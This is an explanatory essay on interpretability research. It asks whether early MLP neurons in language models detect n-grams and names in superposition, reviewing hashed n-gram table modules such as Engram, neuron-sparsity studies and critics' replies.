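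In practice, Garcia and colleagues' most efficient version needed 10–104 times fewer parameters than the 2024 construction, but still about 6–10 times more than MLPs trained by gradient descent. A transformer also needs a gap between correct and incorrect values, because attention never delivers exactly the stored key. Recall in a one-layer transformer became reliable only once this gap was clearly above zero.

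These constructions prove that an MLP can look up more facts than it has neurons, and they make it plausible that such a layer would look disordered to someone inspecting its neurons one at a time. They do not show that Pythia works this way. Its neurons apply GELU to a single projection rather than multiplying two together, and its early layers process many things besides a fixed list of facts. Under the random construction, the hashing neurons would contain no information about the stored names, whereas Pythia's early layers already distinguish known athletes from invented ones.

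## What changes when a model is given a table of n-grams?

A model with a table of n-grams forms its predictions in earlier layers than an ordinary model does, and its early layers resemble the ordinary model's deeper layers. This supports the view that early layers in ordinary models use capacity to recognise n-grams. It is not evidence that they represent n-grams in superposition, because a table would also reduce the work of a layer that had a separate neuron for each common n-gram.

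*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transformer has to rebuild a fixed lookup table every time it reads a familiar name. Its example, from earlier work with Patchscopes, is the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The token's vectors decode to a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1–2, to a royal title at layer 4, and not to Diana herself until layer 6. A table that covers three-word phrases could supply "Princess of Wales" in one step, though the model would still have to connect it with "Diana".

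### Tables at the input

The simplest designs change only the model's input. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes one that averages the current token's embedding with a vector for the last two tokens, another for the last three, and so on. A table cannot have a row for every possible n-gram, so a hash function assigns each n-gram to a row. For a bigram, the row is

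(current token + *V* × previous token) mod *R*

Here each token is represented by its number in the vocabulary, *V* is the vocabulary size and *R* is the number of rows. Suppose "social" is token 300 and "security" is token 500 in a vocabulary of 50,000. The sum is 15,000,500, and dividing it by the number of rows, 1,000,003, leaves a remainder of 455, so "social security" uses row 455. This hash is a fixed formula that the model does not learn, unlike the scrambling of names that Nanda and colleagues hypothesised.

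Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, found that training loss fell steadily as the logarithm of the input vocabulary's size increased. With a large enough vocabulary of multi-token entries, a model performed about as well as an ordinary one twice its size. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) instead describes using a second model to learn the vectors for n-grams. The main model can look up stored copies of these vectors, so the larger table requires no extra computation when the model is in use.

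### How Engram looks up an n-gram

Cheng and colleagues' module, Engram, adds its vectors inside the network. In their 27-billion-parameter model, it does this at layers 2 and 15, before each layer's attention. The lookup has five steps:

1. **Form the key.** Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a 128,000-token vocabulary by 23%.
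2. **Hash it.** Eight hash functions each map the bigram to a row in a separate table. Another eight do the same for the trigram.
3. **Combine the rows.** Engram joins the 16 retrieved rows into one vector *e*. Two learned matrices turn *e* into a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*.
4. **Check the context.** A gate compares *k* with the residual stream *h*. It gives a number α between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context.
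5. **Write the result.** Engram multiplies *v* by α, mixes in values from a few earlier positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The formula for the gate is

α = sigmoid(norm(*h*) · norm(*k*) / √*d*)

where *d* is the width of the stream and norm rescales a vector to length √*d*, ignoring learned scaling factors. The input to the sigmoid is therefore √*d* times the cosine similarity of *h* and *k*. With a width of 2,560, a similarity of 0.1 gives α = 0.99 and a similarity of −0.1 gives α = 0.01, so the gate can be highly selective.

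The eight tables reduce the harm from collisions, which occur when different n-grams share a row. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters, in which each table has about 16 million rows. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion bigrams, or about 600 per row. But two bigrams that share a row in one table almost never share a row in all eight.

Engram uses the same kind of shared code as the example with three neurons per bigram, but with table rows in place of neurons. Since *v* is a linear function of the joined rows, it is a sum of 16 contributions, one from each table, and a collision in one table disturbs only that table's contribution. Engram therefore shows that a language model can use shared codes for n-grams, but its designers imposed the sharing, so it isn't evidence that MLP neurons learn to do the same.

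*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that collisions may even help training by making similar n-grams share a vector. But the hash doesn't depend on meaning, so most n-grams that share a vector should be unrelated.

### Performance at matched size

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. To make room for Engram's tables, they removed 17 of the 72 optional experts (small MLPs) in each layer. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

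| Measure | Ordinary model | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (questions about people and things) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

The table improved performance on reasoning tasks more than on factual questions, which is surprising for a table of names and phrases. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing early layers for other work. But the benchmark gains may not be general. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) also replaced some experts with n-gram tables while keeping the total size fixed. The best allocation lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197 but did not clearly improve benchmark results. Adding tables without removing experts did improve most benchmark results.

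The training settings can also exaggerate the gain. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text printed before 1918, with and without a module called Chorus that contains hashed n-gram tables. Choosing the best learning rate separately for each kind of model cut the gain by 34–54%. After this tuning, with tables about as large as the rest of the model, a 16-million-parameter model matched an ordinary one 1.34 times its size, and a 349-million-parameter model matched one 1.16 times its size. Chorus also has a single-token table and other components, which accounted for about a quarter of the gain in the 47-million-parameter model.

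Kocur's results also give modest support to the idea that a table helps partly through detokenization, by joining fragments of words. If so, it should help less when the tokenizer leaves more words whole. With the same number of n-gram rows, the gain at 47 million parameters was 0.034 bits per byte for a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and 0.024 for one of 64,000. With a quarter as many rows, the gains were 0.021 and 0.018, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger vocabulary also has more possible n-grams for the same number of rows, which could also explain the smaller gains.

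Having a table at all may matter more than the details of Engram. *MoME* (2026) reports a comparison in which a plain bigram table gave a lower loss than an adaptation of Engram with about the same number of parameters.

In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two models with n-gram tables, and both learned to make almost no use of them. After pretraining, the average gate values were between 0.0001 and 0.0031, and deleting a table of 1.77 billion parameters changed the larger model's loss by less than 0.001. Vollmer's first explanation is that short convolutions in the layers before the table already combined up to four neighbouring tokens. If so, the result would support the view that early layers process n-grams. But the Qwen Team's model also uses short convolutions before its table, and tables still lowered the loss in the team's experiments.

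Vollmer also blames collisions. Another possible cause is the gate's design. The gate compares the residual stream with a fixed learned vector rather than with the retrieved vector, so it cannot reject a bad lookup while accepting a good one at the same kind of position.

### Early layers with and without the table

Cheng and colleagues compared the insides of their models in two ways. First, they used the logit lens to read a next-token prediction from each layer and measured how far it was from the model's final prediction. The distance was smaller with Engram, especially in the early layers.

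The second comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar to one another. Cheng and colleagues applied it to the last tokens of names. For each layer *j* of the Engram model, they found the five most similar layers of the ordinary model and averaged their numbers, weighted by similarity:

*a*ⱼ = Σ *i* · *S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *S*ᵢⱼ

*S*ᵢⱼ is the CKA similarity between layer *i* of the ordinary model and layer *j* of the Engram model. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the ordinary model, and the researchers conclude that Engram makes the network effectively deeper.

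The averaging inflates the result for the very first layers. If we compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 1 would probably be layers 1–5, which average about 3. The averaging cannot explain the result for layer 5, because its nearest neighbours would be layers 3–7, which average about 5. Comparing two ordinary models with different random starting weights would show how large a shift can arise without a table.

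A more basic limitation of both measurements is that they use the residual stream after the table has written to it. A row for "social security" could directly promote "number" and "benefits" as the next token. The logit lens would then show an earlier prediction even if the early attention and MLP layers worked as before. *The COUNT* (2026), which studies tables of n-gram counts, offers some support for this. Its tables lowered the loss more when they used the model's output vectors for tokens than when they used its input embeddings. Subtracting the table's contribution before comparing layers would help separate what the table supplies from what the layers compute.

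Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, found a smaller shift with a related design. Their table looks up sequences of short binary codes, which the model computes from its hidden vectors, instead of sequences of tokens. Several of the model's middle layers resembled layers two or three deeper in the ordinary model. With one of its 24 layers removed, the model still had a higher average score than the ordinary 24-layer model, 52.1% against 51.5%. But it did worse on two of the five benchmarks, including MMLU, on which both models scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

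If the table helps mainly by relieving early layers of assembling words for later ones, it should help most when placed near the start of the model. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found the lowest loss with the table at layer 2, and the benefit declined with depth. The Qwen Team found that placement made almost no difference. Their loss was 1.585 without a table, 1.541 with one at layer 1, 2 or 25, and at most 1.544 with one at any other layer they tried. A table at layer 25 cannot supply the meaning of a phrase to layers 3–24, so most of the reduction in loss in that model probably came from information that helps predict the next token directly.

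Switching off a table shows how much a trained model depends on it. Without Engram's output, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, but 93% on a reading comprehension test. After Kocur set his models' n-gram tables to zero, they also did worse on a quiz of facts than ordinary models of the same size. The models evidently relied on their tables for some factual recall. But removing a table's output also disrupts later layers, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because the network never trained without it.

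Busigin and Pinter's patching and ablation methods would test detokenization more directly. If the table takes over the early MLPs' role, removing one of those MLPs should damage a word's representation less than it would in a model without the table. The test would need words that the tokenizer splits naturally, because the table would probably not have learned a useful vector for an artificial split such as "fo" + "lder".

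### What would bear on superposition?

A table gives a model another way to recognise n-grams, in addition to its neurons. *Lngram v2* (2026) compares the two kinds of lookup, and the main difference is that neurons can match an input partially, while a table selects one row by exact match. A row for "social security" could replace one neuron dedicated to that phrase or the contributions of many shared neurons, and we could not tell which from the gain in performance.

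Recording individual neurons could show whether a table reduces the number of n-grams each one responds to. Researchers would run the same wide range of text through a model with a table and one without, and list the n-grams that activate each early neuron. In the earlier example of 100,000 bigrams with three neurons each, each neuron responds to about 37 bigrams on average. If a table handled 90,000 of those bigrams and the neurons didn't start responding to new n-grams, the average would fall to about four. In a layer with one neuron per bigram, there would be fewer detectors, but each would still respond to one bigram.

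If neurons respond to fewer unrelated n-grams on average after the model is given a table, that would be evidence that they had been detecting n-grams jointly. No change would be harder to interpret, because the model might use the freed capacity for rarer n-grams or other features. Researchers would also still have to count the n-grams the layer detects.

Neurons that come after the table may respond to an n-gram only because the table has already identified it. The Qwen Team's model with a table at layer 25 would avoid this problem, because its early neurons never receive the table's output. Any change in them would have to come from training.

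The neurons in two separately trained models also don't correspond to each other, so it is hard to tell how the table changed any particular neuron. *Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training* (2026) compares versions of an already trained model after further training with and without n-gram tables. These versions start with identical neurons, so researchers could track how each neuron changes. But the model with the table might keep its old detectors, since limited further training does little to remove them.

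None of these studies examined individual neurons, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of neurons in models with and without an n-gram table.

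## Could the same findings arise without superposition?

Most of these findings could arise without superposition. The recordings from Pythia's neurons are hard to explain if the model only adds up information about separate words. But they are compatible with neurons that each have one broad meaning, and no study has found enough n-grams or names in a single layer to prove that they must share neurons. In 2026, several studies found that individual neurons in newer models are easier to describe than researchers had thought, but none of their overall figures is specific to early layers or to neurons that detect n-grams.

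### Adding two words without an AND

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 when the previous token is "social", and another does when the current token is "security". Their sum is 2 after "social security", 1 after "social worker" or "national security", and 0 after most other text. A probe that applies a threshold of 1.5 to this sum picks out "social security" perfectly, but the probe's threshold computes the AND, and neither neuron does.

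A single neuron could produce the same result by adding 1 for each word, if its activation function is roughly linear in that range. High scores for one-neuron probes therefore don't rule out addition, and neither do the high AUROC scores that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for single transcoder features. Success on many phrases doesn't rule it out either, because each phrase has its own probe and threshold.

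Phrases that contain only one of the two words, such as "national security", can distinguish a neuron that adds from one that acts as an AND gate. After "national security", an adding neuron is half as active as it is after "social security", while an AND gate is inactive. The three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were mostly inactive after phrases with only one of the words, which is strong evidence that these neurons don't simply add.

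This doesn't show that the neurons computed the AND. An attention head might give "social" a high weight only when the current token is a likely partner, in which case its output would already depend on both words. In Llama2-7B, however, the layer 1 attention output after "fo" was nearly the same whether the last token was "lder" or "od", so the AND must arise mostly outside that attention layer.

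The athlete experiments are better evidence against addition because one sport score had to work for all 1,500 names. A linear probe on the summed tokens identified the sport of only about half the held-out athletes, and Nanda and colleagues found that the score exceeded the sum of the tokens' separate effects.

A model may still represent some word pairs only as sums of their words, because its final step, the softmax, can act like an AND. The softmax exponentiates the score of each possible next token to obtain probabilities. If "social" and "security" each add 4 to the score for "number", each word alone multiplies the odds of "number" by about 55, and the two together multiply them by about 2,980. The prediction then depends strongly on the pair even though no neuron has detected it.

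### A rotated or skewed basis

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The features may be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons, they may not be directions at all, or the model may represent a combination without having a feature for it.

The rotated layer described earlier is an example of misaligned features. "Social security" produced activations of (0.71, 0.71) and "prime factors" produced (−0.71, 0.71). Pythia's neurons cannot produce the −0.71, because GELU never outputs less than about −0.17. With ReLU, which has no negative outputs, two phrases' activation vectors can be at right angles only if no neuron is active for both.

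Neurons can each respond to several phrases even when there are no more phrases than neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0.5) for "social security" and (0.5, 1) for "prime factors". Subtracting half the second activation from the first and dividing by 0.75 gives exactly 1 for "social security" and 0 for "prime factors". The shared responses count as superposition under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, even though the layer has only one phrase per neuron. The comparison with random mixtures of neurons does not rule out this kind of skewed basis, because each feature still involves only a few neurons.

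A strict rotation is possible in newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen, whose neurons multiply two quantities and can have large negative activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against such a rotation. They looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, where nothing in training pushes features to align with the axes.

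If the model's features had no special relationship to its neurons, one would not expect such an advantage. However, the MLP's output compresses its activations into fewer dimensions, so it is not just a rotation of them. A direct test would randomly rotate the activations and look for equally small sets.

### Broad categories and their combinations

A neuron that responds to phrases with nothing obvious in common may still have one meaning that covers them all. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern recursive generalization. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

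A neuron's seemingly unrelated inputs may also have a likely next word in common. One neuron in a language model responds to text about the Titanic, and an automated tool reported that it had unrelated functions as well. Cammarata found that in those cases the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to follow. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Similarly, a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "blood pressure" might detect nouns that "of" is likely to follow.

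A few neurons with broad meanings could also identify a phrase together. Suppose that one neuron responds to phrases about government benefits, another to phrases that end in "security", and another to fixed two-word expressions:

| Phrase | Government benefits | Ends in "security" | Fixed expression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Food stamps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
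| National security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 2.5 isolates "social security", as it did with the shared code. But each neuron now has a single meaning, and the layer has no separate feature for the phrase. Olah calls this arrangement composition.

If the layer uses composition, phrases with related meanings should share more neurons than unrelated phrases do, and all the phrases that activate a neuron should have some property in common. If it uses an arbitrary shared code, the overlap should have little to do with meaning. Gurnee and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their examples favour an arbitrary code, because "prime factors", "International Coven" and the German fragment "Schönhe" don't seem to have anything in common.

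Proving that no common property exists is hard. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what we accept as a single concept. If the standard is loose enough, any list of phrases is a concept. A reasonable standard is that we can use the description to predict new phrases that activate the neuron. "Nouns that 'of' is likely to follow" meets this standard, but a list of 37 bigrams joined by "or" does not.

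### The missing count

The most common argument for superposition starts from the huge number of names and phrases that language models know. If a layer has a separate feature for each one it handles, and it handles more of them than it has neurons, some neurons must correspond to more than one feature. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it is doubtful that a single layer handles that many names and phrases, or that each one has its own feature.

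A single layer can probably store enough facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models stored facts at close to the best possible rate. One MLP layer of Pythia 2.8B has 10,240 neurons with 5,120 weights each, or about 52 million weights. If each weight held one bit, the layer could store about 2.5 million facts, or about 240 per neuron, even if each fact had 2.5 million possible answers.

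But a model can store many facts with a single feature. A neuron that responds to every baseball player the model knows, and to nothing else, has only one meaning but stores a fact about each player. A neuron with 2,560 input weights can give any desired score to each of 2,560 names, provided that no name's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Three neurons could then store the sports of all 1,500 athletes without any of them responding to unrelated things. Earlier layers would have to make the names' vectors independent in this way, which is roughly what the hashing hypothesis proposes.

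Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models at or near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She thinks that using it everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also sees much more need for compression in the residual stream. In Pythia 1B, for example, the 131,072 MLP neurons across all layers write to a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions.

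Her argument about interference applies least to n-grams, because they are rare and only one n-gram of a given length can end at each token. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for dividing a model's parameters into subcomponents, which produced fewer active MLP subcomponents than there were MLP neurons. This suggests that an MLP may need fewer basic parts than it has neurons. However, one subcomponent could help detect many n-grams, just as one neuron can, so the count doesn't show how many n-grams a layer detects.

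No study has yet listed more n-grams and names represented in one layer than the layer has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compounds in layers of 8,192 neurons. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce much longer lists of features, but their designers choose the number of features.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a feature. Most lists treat each feature as a direction, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four tasks when he added it at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. If strength can change the meaning of a direction, a layer could have more features than directions without packing directions closely. For example, a neuron could represent "social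 security" at an activation of 1 and "prime factors" at 3. But Hewitt trained these vectors to have this effect, so his results don't show how models normally represent phrases.

### Neurons that only look incoherent

Cammarata helped establish the idea that neural networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. The original example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah assumed that the network stored the car there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. A well-known neuron for cats and cars also turned out to respond to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology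 Review coverage.

Cammarata then trained versions of InceptionV1 with improvements that later networks use. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but 99–100% were easy to interpret in the improved version. When he varied the network's size by a factor of 300, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car instead of one, but did not combine unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to superposition.

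Compound words are a harder case because they often have no useful broader category. An image model loses only some detail if it treats a saloon and a hatchback alike. A language model that treated "social security" and "prime factors" alike would make poor predictions after both, unless other neurons distinguished them. An image model could therefore use broad categories while a language model used shared codes for phrases.

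Cammarata estimates that in language models, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2–4%. He cautions that these figures depend on the layer's depth, how one counts weak activations, and what counts as one job.

The 2–4% could still include a whole layer of neurons that are each an arbitrary mixture of unrelated jobs, because one layer in a model with 32 equally wide layers contains 3.1% of the neurons. Busigin and Pinter traced most of the assembly of two-token words in Llama2-7B to a single layer out of 32. This is only a possibility, and the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" suggests that at least some neurons for word fragments are readable.

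### Strong activations and modes

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model relies mainly on its most active neurons. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which 4,096 neurons from the selected experts process each token in each layer. Setting all but the 320 strongest activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

This doesn't count against superposition, which works best when few neurons are active. In the earlier example with 100,000 bigrams, each bigram activates three of 8,192 neurons, or 0.04%. In the random-subset example, the share is still only about 2%. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of activations would preserve either code if nothing else were active. An average loss can also hide large effects on uncommon phrases. If the whole increase fell on one token in twenty, and those tokens started with average loss, their loss would rise by 58%. Measuring the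 loss on tokens immediately after compounds would show whether weak activations matter there.

The study's analysis of what neurons do is more relevant. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron's important activations and which later neurons those activations affected. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into *modes*, and found from these that most neurons have a single or dominant function. One neuron for "Colorado" had a rare mode for "tornado", which may reflect the words' shared ending.

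The study also includes baselines with random directions, an important control because a method that found one clear mode in any direction would show nothing special about neurons. Tracing earlier neurons is also less informative for detokenization, since a neuron in layer 1 has only one MLP layer before it.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

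These are impressive results for short descriptions, but random text is an easy comparison. Gurnee and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they tested near misses, which could not reveal responses to unrelated phrases. A good test of an n-gram neuron would include both random text and near misses. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and they present two case studies of how a model separates a neuron's different meanings.

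The tasks that Arora and colleagues studied also provide little evidence about n-grams. In the subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. This preference was measured as the difference in score between the singular and plural verb. Neurons that only help to identify a word such as "secretaries" would affect both scores about equally, so they would mostly go undetected. In another task, small groups of neurons represented the state in which a city lies, and steering them changed the model's answer. This task is closer to looking up a name, but it doesn't show how the model recognised the name.

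### What a neuron writes and what makes it fire

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons from the output side and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples shows why this result doesn't establish what makes a neuron fire. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in an unrelated prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel.

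Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that a neuron's output vector is fixed, and the input changes only its strength and sign. A neuron can therefore respond to many unrelated phrases while writing a single concept. If "John" is the right contribution in two contexts, the neuron doesn't need to distinguish them, and sharing it causes no interference.

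A shared code for n-grams would look different on the output side. Suppose that each of the 100,000 bigrams has its own random unit direction in a 2,048-dimensional stream, and that each neuron's output vector is the sum of the directions for its 37 bigrams. This vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.16 with each of those directions, so it would not clearly represent a single phrase. But when the three "social security" neurons fire together, their outputs add up, and a readout along the "social security" direction gives about 3. Reading along the direction of any of the 108 or so bigrams that share one of these neurons gives about 1, and the result for an unrelated bigram is typically less than 0.5 in size.

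If early neurons each turned out to write one clear concept, that would therefore be evidence against this kind of output. The layer could still detect phrases jointly, with each neuron writing something common to all the phrases it responds to.

Shone and Dunlap's method may be less reliable in the early layers. It relies on the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a change at one layer affects later output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average. Their improved version leaves out most of those positions and includes a correction from the R-lens, a variant intended to be more faithful in early layers.

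An early neuron may also write something that only later MLP layers use, such as part of a multi-token embedding. A lens designed to find words the model is ready to produce could miss it.

Shone and Dunlap also interpret fact storage differently. They confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider the storage both distributed and readable. This supports the idea that composition explains some distributed facts. It doesn't explain the five MLP layers in which Nanda and colleagues could not follow the lookup, because Llama may organise facts differently from Pythia.

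### Replies from critics

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the fullest published test of the sparsity result. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense models that use all their neurons for every token. For each model, it measures how many neurons must stay active to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

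| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Both figures are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported, partly because their test did not remove any activations from their model's "shared expert", which processes every token. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises their share to about 18%. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough.

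inneratom-ai also found that mixture-of-experts neurons can seem more selective than they are. A router sends each expert only certain tokens, so a neuron may never receive the inputs that would reveal its other responses. In two models, sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. This check did not include the Qwen model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

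These results show that a complete explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. It's possible that none of those neurons is polysemantic, since a model could need many neurons that each have one clear meaning.

Other critics question how significant Cammarata's findings are. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internal workings of leading models. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

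Potts has a point about the language-model estimate, which Cammarata himself calls preliminary. Hilton's objection is separate, because even if most neurons had one clear meaning, researchers might still understand very little of how they work together. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This is the main dispute for compound words, since the evidence from Pythia concerns three neurons whose sum identifies a phrase that none identifies alone.

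inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate by labelling neurons. To help settle the question for compound words, such a study would have to sample the early layers separately and include weaker responses to whole n-grams.
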